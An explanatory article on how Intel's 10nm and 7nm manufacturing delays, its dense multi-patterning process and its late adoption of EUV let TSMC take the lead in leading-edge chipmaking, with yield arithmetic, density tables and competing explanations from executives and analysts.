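# Intel's 10nm and 7nm delays and the loss of leading-edge chipmaking to TSMC

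## How chips are made, and Intel's lead before 2015

Intel, the American company whose processors ran most of the world's personal computers, led the world in chip manufacturing until the mid-2010s. Its 10nm manufacturing process then arrived about three years late, its 7nm process was also delayed, and by 2020 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) made the most advanced chips. People still argue over the episode because it now informs national security policy. *How Intel's Innovation Problem Became a National Security Crisis*, published in the policy journal American Affairs in spring 2025, put Taiwan's share of the most advanced chips in US-designed systems at 100 per cent and described Intel as the only American firm in a practical position to build a domestic alternative.

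### Wafers, transistors and yield

A chip factory, or fab, builds hundreds of chips at once on a wafer, a polished disc of silicon that measures 300 mm across in the most advanced fabs. The fab deposits a thin film of material, prints a pattern on it, and etches away the parts that the pattern leaves bare. It repeats this cycle dozens of times to build up the chip in layers. The bottom layers form transistors, and the upper layers form the metal wiring between them. A transistor is an electrical switch in which a tiny electrode, the gate, turns a current on or off. The two states represent the 1s and 0s of computing.

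Lithography is the printing step. The fab coats the wafer with a light-sensitive film and projects light onto it from a mask, a plate that carries the pattern for one layer. A chemical bath then dissolves part of the film, and the rest serves as a stencil for the etch.

Most of the cost of making chips is per wafer, however many transistors the wafer holds. This is the economic basis of Moore's law. In 1965, Intel's cofounder Gordon Moore observed that the number of transistors on a chip was doubling at a regular pace, which later settled at roughly every two years. The strategy scholar Richard Rumelt explains in *Intel's Fall From Grace* that each doubling halves the cost of a transistor.

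The cost of each working chip depends heavily on yield, which the OECD's *The chip landscape* defines as the share of functioning chips per wafer. If a wafer costs $10,000 to process and holds 500 chips, each working chip costs $25 when 400 of them work, but $100 when only 100 do. Small losses at each step compound. In a process of 1,000 steps where every step ruins one chip in a thousand at random, the share that survives is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37 per cent. New processes usually start with poor yield, and engineers raise it over months or years by tracing defects to particular steps. A company can therefore truthfully announce a new process, and even ship some chips from it, long before it can sell them in volume at a profit.

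### What a node name measures

A process node is a generation of this manufacturing technology, and the most advanced node in volume production is called the leading edge. Names such as 22nm, 14nm and 10nm look like lengths in nanometres (billionths of a metre), and node names once were lengths. In *The Node Is Nonsense*, the journalist Samuel K. Moore traces the number to two dimensions that were about equal for a long time. These were the length of the transistor's gate and the metal half-pitch, which is half the distance from the start of one wire to the start of the next. Chipmakers shrank both by about 30 per cent per generation, which produced the sequence 90, 65, 45 and 32nm. Since 0.7 × 0.7 is 0.49, each generation fitted the same circuit into about half the area, so a chip of the same size could hold twice as many transistors.

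Gate length and half-pitch diverged in the mid-1990s, when chipmakers began to shrink gates faster than other features to gain speed. Transistors at the 130nm node had 70 nm gates. Later, gates became longer than the node name implied. When Intel introduced its 22nm node in 2011, the gates were 26 nm long, the half-pitch was 40 nm and the narrowest part of the transistor was 8 nm wide, so no important feature measured 22 nm. Chipmakers kept giving new nodes smaller numbers out of habit, and each company chose its numbers in its own way.

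A better yardstick is density, in millions of transistors per square millimetre. Cutress (2021), in *Intel's Process Roadmap to 2025*, compiled the peak figures for each company:

| Node name | Intel | TSMC | Samsung |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16nm/14nm | 44.67 | 28.88 | 33.32 |
| 10nm | 100.76 | 52.51 | 51.82 |
| 7nm | not yet in production | 91.20 | 95.08 |

Intel's 10nm process was nearly twice as dense as TSMC's 10nm and about 10 per cent denser than TSMC's 7nm. Despite their names, Intel's 10nm and TSMC's 7nm were roughly equivalent, but they differed in when each company could make them in volume. The names were confusing partly because TSMC and Samsung gave new numbers to half-steps, while Intel added plus signs to mark improvements to its 14nm process. Cutress recalls that "14++++" became an industry joke. In 2021 Intel abandoned this approach and renamed its future processes. An improved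 version of 10nm became "Intel 7", and the process it had been calling 7nm became "Intel 4".

Density has its own weaknesses as a measure. Some kinds of circuit pack more tightly than others, so a chip's density figure depends on which circuits are counted. *Intel on Moore's Law* (Pell, 2017) reprints an Intel text in which Mark Bohr, the company's process specialist, proposed a weighted average of two standard building blocks. It added 0.6 times the density of a simple four-transistor logic gate to 0.4 times the density of a larger and very common storage circuit. The proposal was reasonable, but it also suited Intel, which at the time had a very dense 10nm process on paper and no volume production from it, because density doesn't measure yield.

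### DUV, EUV and multi-patterning

How fine a pattern a machine can print depends mainly on the light. The smallest half-pitch it can print is k × λ / NA, where λ is the wavelength, NA (numerical aperture) measures how wide a cone of light the lens can focus, and k is a factor that engineers can reduce through better techniques, but not below 0.25 in a single exposure.

Throughout Intel's lead at the finest nodes, the industry's best production tool was deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography with a wavelength of 193 nm. To print smaller features, engineers filled the gap between lens and wafer with water, which raised NA to 1.35, and distorted the masks so that the light's interference would produce the shapes they wanted. At that wavelength and NA, the formula gives a minimum feature size of about 36 nm. *Light and lasers*, by the Dutch machine maker ASML, gives 38 nm as the feature size that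 such light can print.

Intel's 22nm process had a half-pitch of 40 nm, just within that limit. The finest wires in the 14nm process repeated every 52 nm, a half-pitch of 26 nm, which is too small to print with a single DUV exposure.

Chipmakers got past the limit with multi-patterning. In the simplest form, the designer divides a set of closely spaced lines between two masks, with the odd-numbered lines on one and the even-numbered lines on the other. The fab prints and etches the odd lines, coats the wafer again, and prints the even lines into the gaps, so each exposure only has to handle lines at twice the final spacing. This requires an extra mask and more time in the fab, and it adds steps at which something can go wrong. Alignment also gets harder. If the second set of lines lands a few nanometres off centre, one gap narrows and the next widens, which can be enough to make a chip fail.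 Splitting a pattern in two is manageable, but *Intel Delays Mass Production of 10 nm CPUs to 2019* (Shilov, 2018) reported that by 10nm Intel was exposing the wafer up to six times to draw certain features.

The alternative was extreme ultraviolet lithography (EUV), which uses light with a wavelength of 13.5 nm, about a fourteenth of the DUV wavelength. ASML, in *EUV lithography systems*, puts the resolution of its machines at 13 nm. One EUV exposure can therefore replace several DUV ones. But the light is hard to produce and steer. A powerful laser hits droplets of molten tin and turns them into a plasma that emits light at the right wavelength. As the engineering society IEEE explains in *Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography*, glass and all gases absorb this light, so the machine must use mirrors instead of lenses and keep the light's whole path in a near-vacuum. ASML is the only company that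 sells EUV machines, and American Affairs puts their price at $250 million to $400 million each.

Intel had backed EUV early, as a member of the consortium that began developing it at an American national laboratory in 1997. But the technology was still immature in the mid-2010s, and Rumelt says nobody could predict when it would be ready. A fab needs EUV for nodes of 5nm and below, according to the OECD. One DUV exposure was enough at 22nm, so for the several years between those nodes, manufacturers had to judge how far to stretch DUV. Intel's managers had reason to feel confident about stretching it. In 2017, when the 10nm process was already behind schedule, Stacy Smith, who ran the company's manufacturing, wrote in another of the texts Pell reprinted that "in retrospect, 193 nm wasn't even a speed bump".

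### Integrated manufacturers and foundries

Intel designed its own chips and made them in its own fabs, which makes it an integrated manufacturer. This was how the industry worked when Gordon Moore and Robert Noyce founded the company in 1968. Two developments later made it easier to separate design from manufacturing. Better design software, much of it funded by US defence research in the late 1970s and 1980s, let engineers finish a chip design away from the factory that would make it. In 1987 Morris Chang founded TSMC, which *Semiconductors and the Semiconductor Industry* (Congressional Research Service, 2023) identifies as the first pure-play foundry, a company that manufactures other companies' designs and sells no chips of its own.

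Few investors were eager to back TSMC, and Intel turned down its founder, Morris Chang. Taiwan's government put up almost half of the starting capital, and the Dutch electronics company Philips contributed a little over a quarter, along with its production technology.

The foundry's customers became known as fabless companies because they own no fabs. Nvidia has never had one, and AMD, Intel's direct rival in PC processors, gave up its own. Equipment for a single existing factory shell could cost $7 billion, according to Smith's text. A fabless company avoids that cost, and a foundry can spread it over many customers. Because TSMC sells no products of its own, those customers need not worry about handing their designs to a competitor. By the start of the 2020s, foundries owned more than 80 per cent of the world's capacity for logic chips, which process data, according to the Congressional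 Research Service.

For a long time, though, integration looked like the stronger model at the leading edge, and Rumelt gives a persuasive account of why. Every process has design rules that limit the shapes a chip designer may draw. A foundry needs rules loose enough for a wide range of customers, but Intel had only its own designers to satisfy, so it could ban any layout that printed badly. The resulting uniform, grid-like patterns constrained its designers but raised yields on new processes. Intel's process engineers could also tune a new process for one kind of product, fast processors for PCs and servers, and take risks on new materials and transistor structures before the foundries did.

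High profits also helped Intel keep its lead. Through the 1990s and early 2000s it earned gross margins of 50 to 60 per cent, compared with 3 to 22 per cent at most chipmakers, largely because PC software ran on Intel's type of processor. In 2011 it spent $8.4 billion on research and development, more than AMD's entire revenue. But sales of Intel's own products had to fund every new process, which left the company vulnerable if those products stopped selling in large numbers at high prices.

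### Intel's record up to 14nm

Shilov lists the year in which Intel first produced chips at each node:

| Node | First production | Years since the previous node |
|---|---|---|
| 180nm | 1999 | |
| 130nm | 2001 | 2 |
| 90nm | 2003 | 2 |
| 65nm | 2005 | 2 |
| 45nm | 2007 | 2 |
| 32nm | 2009 | 2 |
| 22nm | 2011 | 2 |
| 14nm | 2014 | 3 |

Intel introduced six new nodes at a steady pace over twelve years, in line with the industry's shared technical roadmap at the time, which aimed for a new generation every two years. Intel's advantage was that it reached each node sooner. Rumelt estimates that it stayed about 18 months ahead of competitors between 1990 and 2009, and cites the transitions from 90nm down to 32nm as evidence. Rumelt gives no dates for the competitors, so the figure is best treated as an informed judgement.

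Two rough comparisons suggest that Intel's lead was, if anything, longer in the years just after 2009. At 22nm, Intel moved to the FinFET, a transistor that leaks less because its gate wraps around the upright fin that carries the current. TSMC began producing its first FinFET process about three years later. TSMC also took until its 10nm process to exceed the density of Intel's 14nm process, and then only by about 18 per cent on Cutress's figures. TSMC's 10nm reached mass production in early 2017, more than two years after Intel's 14nm.

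Smith's 2017 claim that Intel had "about a three-year lead" therefore had some basis. But it rested on a process that Intel had introduced in 2014, and such a lead shrinks by a month for every month without a successor.

The 14nm process had also come late. In September 2013 Intel showed a laptop with a 14nm processor, and Brian Krzanich, then chief executive, said that such chips would ship by the end of the year. The first ones went on sale in September 2014. 14nm was also the first node at which Intel's finest wires were too small for a single DUV exposure. This may have contributed to the delay, because multi-patterning can lower yield, but a new process changes many things at once, so the timing doesn't prove it. Intel still kept to its old timetable for the next node and scheduled the first 10nm processors for the second half of 2016.

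## The 10nm process and its delays, 2015 to 2019

Intel wanted its 10nm process to fit 2.7 times as many transistors into a square millimetre as 14nm did, a bigger increase than at any of its previous three nodes. In Intel's *INTC Q1 2018 Earnings Call* (2018), Krzanich compared this with 2.4 times for the step to 14nm and 1.5 to 2.0 times for a typical step at other manufacturers.

The ambition had an economic motive, which Mistry (2017) explained to investors in *10 nm technology leadership*. New nodes were taking longer than two years, and multi-patterning made each wafer more expensive to process. If each node packed in more than twice as many transistors, the cost per transistor could keep falling at the old rate. But this made the schedule even more important, because a 2.7-fold increase matches a doubling every two years only if it arrives within about two years and ten months. TOP500's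 *Intel Holds Pep Rally for Moore's Law* pointed out that a gap of three and a half years was already too long. The actual gap between 14nm and volume production of 10nm was about five years.

### The density sum

Designers assemble most of a processor from standard cells, which are small ready-made blocks such as a single logic gate. The area of a cell depends on its height and on the gate pitch, the distance from the start of one transistor gate to the start of the next. Mistry gave these dimensions:

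| | 14nm | 10nm | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate pitch | 70 nm | 54 nm | 0.77 |
| Minimum metal pitch | 52 nm | 36 nm | 0.69 |
| Fin pitch | 42 nm | 34 nm | 0.81 |
| Cell height | 399 nm | 272 nm | 0.68 |
| Millions of transistors per sq mm | 37.5 | 100.8 | 2.69 |

WikiChip Fuse's *IEDM 2017 + ISSCC 2018* (2018), which covers Intel's later technical presentations, lists the same 10nm pitches.

Multiplying the shrink in gate pitch by the shrink in metal pitch gives a rough increase in transistor density of 70/54 × 52/36 = 1.87, slightly less than the usual doubling. To reach 2.7, Intel needed another factor of about 1.44 from tighter cell layouts.

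Using cell height instead of metal pitch gives a density increase of 1.90 times, and two layout changes in Mistry's slides explain most of the rest. One saved about 10 per cent of the area and the other about 20 per cent. Together they multiply density by 1/(0.9 × 0.8), or 1.39, for a total of 2.64. The small remaining gap is within rounding error.

### Four techniques

**Self-aligned quadruple patterning (SAQP)** produced the finest lines. WikiChip Fuse describes the sequence for the transistor fins:

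1. The fab prints temporary ridges at a pitch of 136 nm, which one DUV exposure can manage.
2. It coats the ridges with a thin film and etches the film off the flat surfaces, which leaves a narrow wall on each side of every ridge.
3. It removes the ridges. Each one leaves two walls behind, so the pitch is now 68 nm.
4. It etches this pattern into a second temporary layer and repeats the trick, which leaves walls at a pitch of 34 nm. These are the stencil for the fins.

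The method is "self-aligned" because the films set the position of the new lines, so the fab doesn't have to line up a second exposure with the first. It adds three etches and one deposition to the double version that Intel already used. Errors in the width of the ridges or the thickness of either film make the gaps between the lines uneven.

SAQP also produces only long parallel lines, which the fab must cut into useful segments with further exposures. Dick James, of the chip-analysis firm TechInsights, found that later versions of the 10nm process used three cutting masks for the fins and four for the lowest metal layer. Including the exposure that prints the ridges, the fins needed four exposures and the metal layer five, in line with Krzanich's description of four, five or six layers of patterning for one feature. Intel used SAQP for the fins and the two lowest metal layers. According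 to *Intel 10nm* (McLellan, 2018), no one had used SAQP in a logic process before.

**Cobalt wiring** was meant to solve problems that copper has in very thin wires. Current gradually pushes copper atoms along the wire until a gap opens, an effect called electromigration. Copper must also be surrounded by a barrier and a liner, which engineers could not make much thinner than a few nanometres. If these take up 3 nm on each side of an 18 nm wire, only two-thirds of the width is left for copper, which raises the wire's resistance. Electrons in such a narrow wire also collide with its sides more often, raising the resistance further.

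In bulk, cobalt has almost four times the electrical resistance of copper. But WikiChip Fuse explains that cobalt needs only a single film about 1 nm thick, and that narrow wires raise its resistance less because its electrons travel a much shorter distance between collisions. Intel used cobalt in the two lowest wiring layers and reported five to ten times better resistance to electromigration. It also replaced tungsten with cobalt in the contacts that join the wiring to the transistors.

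**Contact over active gate** placed the gate's electrical connection directly above the transistor. Chipmakers had traditionally extended the gate beyond the working part of the transistor and connected to it there. This wasted space but kept the connection away from the transistor's other two terminals, which sit close by on either side of the gate. To prevent short circuits in the new design, Intel capped the gate with silicon nitride and the neighbouring contacts with silicon carbide, so that an etch through one material would leave the other intact. The 10 per cent saving in area required three extra steps, according to WikiChip Fuse: an etch, a deposition and a polish.

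**The single dummy gate** saved about 20 per cent. A dummy gate is a non-working gate that isolates a cell from its neighbour. In the 14nm process each cell had its own dummy gate at the edge, so two stood side by side at each boundary. In the 10nm process neighbouring cells shared one, which was in practice a deep trench.

### Why more patterning lowers yield

Each additional exposure raises costs and adds coating, etching and cleaning steps, any of which can leave a particle or a misplaced edge.

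A simple formula shows what this does to yield. If defects fall at random, with an average of D per square centimetre, the share of chips of area A that have no defect is

Y = exp(−A × D)

The figures below are invented, to show how the formula behaves:

| Defects per sq cm | Yield of a 1 sq cm chip | Yield of a 6 sq cm chip |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 61% | 5% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 55% |

These figures are close to real ones. TechSpot's *Former Intel CEO Pat Gelsinger defends Intel 18A* puts TSMC's 7nm and 5nm processes at about 0.33 defects per square centimetre a year before volume production. At that density, the small chip would yield 72 per cent and the large one 14 per cent.

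D is the total from all steps. Suppose that each patterning pass adds 0.01 defects per square centimetre (another invented figure). A layer that needs one pass lowers the 6 sq cm chip's yield by about 6 per cent, while one that needs six passes lowers it by about 30 per cent. The formula leaves out faults that aren't random, such as a set of cuts that lands off-centre across a whole wafer, and multi-patterning makes those more likely too.

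Manufacturing defects reduce yields most for large chips, so a process that is good enough for a small laptop chip can be unusable for a server chip. This was a problem for Intel because its most profitable products were large server processors.

### The schedule slips

According to Shilov, the first rumours of trouble appeared in early 2015, when Intel put off installing its 10nm equipment. On that July's earnings call (*Q2 FY2015 · Earnings Call Transcript*, 2015), Krzanich delayed the first 10nm product, a processor code-named Cannon Lake, from the second half of 2016 to the second half of 2017. He blamed the growing number of multi-patterning steps and the lack of EUV, and said that Intel's last two transitions had each taken about two and a half years. When an analyst observed that competitors now seemed likely to reach their own 10nm at the same time, Krzanich replied that Intel's lead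 would not change much, because its date referred to "millions of units and large volumes", not samples.

In January 2017 Intel demonstrated a working Cannon Lake system. In March Mistry told investors that 10nm manufacturing was on track to start in the second half of the year and that the process was "a full generation ahead" of other companies' 10nm processes. By January 2018 Intel was shipping Cannon Lake, but only in small volumes, which did not meet Krzanich's 2015 standard for a launch. The chips had two processor cores, and some came without graphics. Shilov could not get Intel to say who was buying them.

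TechInsights examined a chip from a Lenovo laptop and, as TechPowerUp reported, found the 54 nm and 36 nm pitches and the full 2.7-fold increase in density. Intel could therefore make the chips it had designed, but it couldn't yet make enough working ones at an acceptable cost.

In April 2018 Krzanich moved volume production from the second half of 2018 to some time in 2019. He said Intel understood the yield problems and had worked out fixes, but that these would take time to put in place. When an analyst asked why Intel didn't skip 10nm and go straight to 7nm, he answered that the lessons of 10nm would carry over, and that about 80 per cent of the equipment could move from one node to the next.

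Krzanich resigned in June 2018 over a past relationship with an employee, and finance chief Bob Swan replaced him, at first as interim chief executive. Laptop processors made on 10nm arrived in volume in the second half of 2019. bit-tech's *Intel CEO blames aggression for 10nm missteps* (2019) reported that high-performance server parts would not follow until 2020. The delay was about three years from the original date in late 2016, or four from an earlier target of 2015, which some reports use.

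### What Intel sold in the meantime

Intel filled the gap with more 14nm products. It added Kaby Lake to the roadmap in 2015, followed it with Coffee Lake in late 2017, and scheduled Whiskey Lake for PCs and Cascade Lake for servers in 2018. Krzanich told analysts that refinements to the process and the chip designs had raised performance by more than 70 per cent since the first 14nm products.

Customers kept buying Intel's chips during the delay. Revenue in the first quarter of 2018 was $16.1 billion, a record for a first quarter, and data-centre revenue rose 24 per cent. On the same Intel call, Krzanich said that the strength of 14nm gave the company "breathing room" to repair 10nm. It did, but strong sales also hid the harm from the delay, which was holding up new chip designs. Tom's Hardware's *Intel's 10nm Is Broken, Delayed Until 2019* noted that Intel had been selling processors based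 on the same underlying design, Skylake, since 2015.

### Krzanich's and Swan's explanations

In April 2018, Krzanich blamed the delays on an overly aggressive density target ("we bit off a little too much") and on defects from the heavy multi-patterning that 10nm needed as the last Intel process without EUV. Swan mainly blamed the target. *Intel's New CEO Blames Years-Long Chip Delay on Being Too 'Aggressive'* (Pressman, 2019) reports his view that past success in "defying the odds" had led Intel to set harder goals just as progress was getting harder. Bit-tech also quoted him as saying that Intel had "prioritised performance when predictability was really important". Both men acted on the diagnosis, with Krzanich setting the target for 7nm at 2.4 times and Swan promising 2.0 by 2019.

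The target alone is a weak explanation for the delays. *Intel's 10nm was definitely NOT too ambitious*, a 2018 forum post, notes that TSMC was already producing its 7nm process in volume with the same 54 nm gate pitch as Intel's 10nm and a tighter fin pitch, 30 nm against 34 nm. The post also argues that the step to 14nm had been just as large. Mistry's slides support this on one measure, showing logic circuits shrinking to 0.37 of their former area at both steps. The 14nm process was late by months rather than years.

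The density target may still be partly to blame. TSMC reached those dimensions in two smaller steps, starting with its own 10nm process, and could learn from the first before taking the second. But the target could cause defects only indirectly, by committing Intel to particular techniques that could fail.

Ann Kelleher, who took over Intel's process development in 2020, said that 10nm would not have had the same trouble if EUV had been ready when Intel defined the process (Cutress, 2022, *AnandTech Interview with Dr. Ann Kelleher*). By the time it was ready, Intel could no longer fit it into the design. Her account is plausible, since EUV would have spared Intel much of the multi-patterning. Pat Gelsinger, Intel's chief executive from 2021, was harsher, calling the company's bet against EUV "a fundamental mistake" in an interview quoted in *What happened to Intel?*

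But TSMC had no EUV for its first 7nm process either. A contributor to the industry forum SemiWiki points out that it added EUV layers only after 7nm was in volume production. So the lack of EUV can't by itself explain why Intel fell behind. It was a constraint on everyone, and Intel's design ran into it harder. Double patterning takes DUV down to a pitch of about 40 nm. TSMC's finest wires had a 40 nm pitch. Intel's had a 36 nm pitch, and those 4 nm pushed it from double to quadruple patterning. (Intel also used SAQP on a wiring layer with a 40 nm pitch, so this can't be the whole story.)

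According to WikiChip Fuse's *A Look At Intel 4 Process Technology*, Intel chose 36 nm because it put three wires above every two gates, which gave designers more places to connect to each cell. But some cells no longer lined up with the wires above them, and Intel had to maintain two versions of its cell library.

The number of new techniques is the more convincing explanation. SemiAnalysis' *Intel on the Brink of Death* attributes the bad yields to the combination of quadruple patterning, cobalt wiring and contact over active gate. If four techniques each have an independent 80 per cent chance of being ready on time, there is only a 41 per cent chance that all four will be. Combining new techniques also makes faults harder to trace. A broken connection in the lowest wiring layer might come from the patterning, a badly placed cut or the cobalt, and engineers may need several rounds of test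 wafers to find out which.

Intel's next process provides some evidence of what went wrong with 10nm. For Intel 4, the renamed 7nm, the company replaced cobalt wires with cobalt-lined copper, made the 36 nm pitch almost 1.4 times as wide, and confined wire ends to a fixed grid. WikiChip Fuse calls cobalt much harder to work with and mentions speculation that it contributed to the yield trouble. James, who calls the cobalt wiring "a bit of a misstep", found cobalt-lined copper in an Apple chip that TSMC made in 2015, so a less risky option existed well before Intel had 10nm working. Intel also reduced risk by limiting what Intel 4 had to support. Real World Technologies' *Intel 4 Process Scales Logic with Design, Materials, and EUV* notes that the company left out the high-density cells that graphics chips need and saved a broader set of features for a follow-on process.

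This evidence doesn't prove which technique did the most damage. EUV made some of the techniques unnecessary, so Intel might have dropped them even if they had worked well. Intel also kept contact over active gate, which Kelleher said "had its benefits". Chipmakers rarely publish the yield of individual steps, so outsiders can't tell how much of the three-year delay each of the four techniques caused.

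Kelleher's account of later changes suggests that Intel's planning was also at fault. From August 2020 Intel formally assessed the risks of each new process, prepared fallback plans and decided in advance when to switch to them. It also began designing processes so that it could adopt a new lithography machine as soon as the machine was ready. The 10nm design lacked this flexibility, so once its techniques proved immature, Intel could only keep trying to fix them. In April 2018 Krzanich nevertheless told analysts that Intel did not expect the same kind of trouble at 7nm, because it would use EUV and a lower density target.

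## How TSMC overtook Intel, and why

TSMC overtook Intel while Intel was still fixing its 10nm process. In April 2018, Krzanich postponed volume production of 10nm until 2019. That same month, TSMC announced that its 7nm process, roughly equivalent to Intel's 10nm, was already in volume production. By 2020, TSMC was a full node ahead.

| Year | TSMC | Intel |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 10nm | More 14nm products |
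| 2018 | 7nm, with DUV only | 10nm in small numbers |
| 2019 | Improved 7nm, with some EUV | 10nm laptop chips in volume |
| 2020 | 5nm, with more EUV | 7nm postponed |
| 2023 | 3nm | 7nm, renamed Intel 4, with EUV |

### TSMC's smaller steps

According to density figures that Cutress compiled, TSMC's 10nm process fitted 1.8 times as many transistors into a given area as its 16nm process, and its 7nm process fitted 1.7 times as many as its 10nm process, for a total increase of 3.2 times. This was more than the 2.7 times that Intel tried to achieve in a single step, but TSMC had a working process in production after the first of its two steps.

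TSMC adopted EUV just as gradually. Its first 7nm process used no EUV and still needed quadruple patterning for the fins, but its design rules left enough room to cut the finest wires with a single mask, while James counted four cut masks for Intel's lowest metal layer. TSMC then switched up to four layers to EUV in an improved 7nm process, which reached high volume in October 2019, before relying on EUV more heavily for 5nm.

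Starting with a few layers made sense because EUV machines were slower. A DUV machine of the time could expose about 6,000 wafers a day, and an EUV machine about 1,500. EUV therefore matched DUV's speed only on layers that needed four DUV exposures, and DUV was still twice as fast on a layer that needed two.

Samsung, the other leading-edge foundry, adopted EUV faster, using it in its 7nm process from the start. It began trial production in October 2018 and had a phone chip on the market in August 2019. Its 7nm process was also slightly denser than TSMC's. But early use of EUV did not put Samsung ahead. In *The Most Amazing — and Dangerous — Technology in the World* (Klein, 2023), Tufts University historian Chris Miller said that TSMC made 90 per cent of the most advanced processors and Samsung the rest. Samsung then had yield problems at 3nm, where it had also switched to a new type of transistor.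 In 2025 American Affairs described it as trying to leapfrog to 2nm, which left TSMC with an effective monopoly at the leading edge.

The next generation of EUV machines, called high-NA because their optics focus a wider cone of light, supports the same conclusion. Intel already uses them in volume manufacturing, according to TechInsights' *The Chip Insider*. Ars Technica's *Top chipmakers embrace ASML's $400M machines, agree to crucial chipmaking change* reported in September 2026 that TSMC and Samsung plan to adopt them over the next several years. TSMC reached both 3nm and 2nm without them.

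The stronger criticism of Intel is that it backed DUV alone, and the claim that it fell behind because it skipped EUV is too simple. In an interview on Decoder, the technology site The Verge's podcast, Miller defended the original bet. He said that EUV was a decade late and that until 2015 nobody could be sure it would ever work at a reasonable cost, whereas everyone knew that DUV machines worked. He thought Intel's mistake was to back only one of the two. The programme also replayed Gelsinger's verdict that Intel should "at a minimum" have run an EUV programme in parallel. Asked whether Intel's failed techniques were why it trailed TSMC at node after node, Miller said they were "part of the reason".

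### The 7nm delay

On 23 July 2020 Swan told analysts that Intel's 7nm process was twelve months behind schedule. Pressman (2020) reported in *Intel has fallen behind again on its next big chip manufacturing improvement* that a defect was keeping yields too low for economical production. Swan said that Intel had found the cause and saw "no fundamental roadblocks", and that the first products would arrive in late 2022 or early 2023. If he was wrong, Intel was prepared to make its chips in "our fabs or somebody else's". No Intel chief executive had previously offered outside manufacturing as a fallback for the company's main products.

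Investors no longer took Intel's strong sales as evidence that its fabs were working well. Its shares fell 10 per cent in after-hours trading and AMD's rose 7 per cent, although Intel had reported the same day that revenue was up 20 per cent to $19.7 billion, over $1 billion more than analysts expected.

The new schedule slipped too. Rumelt dates volume production to late 2023, against an original target of 2021, and names mask defects as one of the main problems. Mask defects are worse than stray particles because they print again with every exposure, dozens of times on each wafer, while a particle usually spoils one chip.

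This second delay casts doubt on the explanations that Krzanich and Swan gave for the first. They had blamed 10nm's delay on its density target and on multi-patterning without EUV. The 7nm process used EUV, and Intel had cut the density target from 2.7 times to 2.4 and then to 2.0, but the process was still about two years late. Either Intel was unlucky twice or it had a problem that went beyond the 10nm recipe, and a good account of the company's decline has to cover both processes.

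The way Intel introduced EUV may be part of the explanation. TSMC gained experience with EUV on a few layers of a process that already worked without it. Intel first used it in production on a process that depended on it, so a problem with EUV held up the whole node. This was similar to the planning failure at 10nm, and Kelleher's system of risk assessments and fallbacks began only in August 2020, a month after Swan's announcement.

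### AMD's gains and Apple's departure

AMD no longer owned fabs, so it could get ahead of Intel by buying manufacturing from TSMC. In 2019 it launched server processors with up to 64 cores, made mainly on TSMC's 7nm process, while Intel was still selling 14nm server chips. *Solving America's Chip Manufacturing Crisis*, published in American Affairs in summer 2025, reports that Intel's share of the market it splits with AMD fell to about 80 per cent in 2023 and was nearing 75 per cent by late 2024. SemiWiki puts AMD's share of server units in the high 20s.

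Intel's design problems, as well as TSMC's manufacturing, contributed to AMD's surge. SemiWiki counts the bugs and postponements of Intel's Sapphire Rapids server processor among the reasons for it. SemiAnalysis estimates that Intel's products use about twice as much silicon as those of the best competitors, and argues that a superior process had hidden weak designs for decades. If so, losing the manufacturing lead both took away an advantage of Intel's chips and exposed their design problems.

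Apple said in June 2020, a month before Intel's 7nm announcement, that it would drop Intel's processors from its Macs. Four years of 10nm delays may have contributed to the decision. Apple had designed its own phone chips for years, and it used that experience, a processor architecture from the British company Arm, and TSMC's fabs to make the M1, which gave its laptops much better battery life. It also wrote software that translated old Mac programs for the new chip, which removed the main reason to stay with Intel. Amazon also adopted its own Arm-based processors in its data centres. One of its executives said in late 2024 that they had made up more than half of the processor capacity Amazon installed over the previous two years.

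### A company built around one product

Miller's history of the industry, *Chip War* (2022), explains Intel's decline more broadly, with chapters on the "innovator's dilemma" and on how Intel forgot to innovate. The innovator's dilemma is the management scholar Clayton Christensen's term for how a successful company can fail through sensible decisions. The company focuses on its best customers and passes over new markets that seem too small, and one of those markets later outgrows its old business.

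In a podcast interview, Sixth Street's *Chris Miller, Author of "Chip War"*, Miller said Intel's problem was that it was "too successful". People replaced their PCs every few years, and every PC needed a processor from either Intel or AMD. With an almost guaranteed income, Intel lost its focus "like many monopolies". It turned down Apple's request for an iPhone chip because it expected low volume, fell behind on AI, and missed deadlines for new technologies.

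Intel's failure to win the iPhone chip business is a textbook case of the innovator's dilemma. The missed deadlines don't fit that pattern, because 10nm was an unusually ambitious process for Intel's core product, not a neglected side business. Complacency might explain why managers were so sure 10nm would succeed, but it doesn't explain the technical failure.

Miller's better argument for the manufacturing side, which he made to Klein, is that a chipmaker gets data from every chip it produces, so the largest producer has the most chances to improve its process. The phone business that Intel declined is now a large part of TSMC's. According to American Affairs, Apple reportedly provides 40 per cent of TSMC's revenue. According to SemiAnalysis, TSMC's sales of 7nm wafers had already passed 500,000 when Intel's 10nm chips reached the market in quantity, and TSMC was sending out samples of 5nm.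 Volume explains well why the gap kept widening, but it explains less well how the gap opened, because Intel's 10nm and 7nm processes both ran into trouble before they reached volume production.

Like Miller, Rumelt traces the decline to Intel's success, but he blames specialisation rather than lost focus. Intel had fitted its research, design rules and software to x86, the family of processors that PC programs run on. This specialisation had kept Intel ahead, but it made other products hard to build. Intel's 1998 graphics chip fell short because layout rules meant for fast processors didn't allow the wide data paths that graphics needs. Its phone chips of 2012 and 2013 lacked a built-in 4G modem and several other parts that phone makers wanted on the same chip. High margins on x86 also made less profitable markets look unattractive.

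Of the broad explanations, Rumelt's is the most specific about the 7nm problem. EUV required much closer work with outside companies, including ASML and the suppliers of chip-design software. Intel was used to its own tools and methods, and Rumelt holds that its dependence on them contributed to the mask defects. On this account, EUV could not solve Intel's problems because it exposed a weakness the company already had. The link between in-house tools and mask defects is plausible, but Rumelt gives no evidence from inside the factory. Intel had also been just as specialised in 2011, when it was about three years ahead of TSMC, so specialisation can only be the cause in combination with a change in the technology, which is roughly what Rumelt argues.

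### Money, management and culture

A more popular explanation is that Intel gave shareholders money it should have spent on engineering. SemiAnalysis, which calls this malpractice, reports that Intel spent more than $36 billion on share buybacks during Swan's tenure, almost as much as the $38 billion it invested in fabs and other capital equipment. Rumelt, however, calls the whole explanation "basically wrongheaded".

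Rumelt's account fits the dates of the 10nm delay better, because Swan took charge in June 2018, nearly three years after Krzanich announced the first delay. The buybacks could have affected 7nm, for example if Intel had needed the money for a second development team. But a company that can return $36 billion to shareholders can afford a second team, and it is harder to explain why Intel's managers didn't think they needed one.

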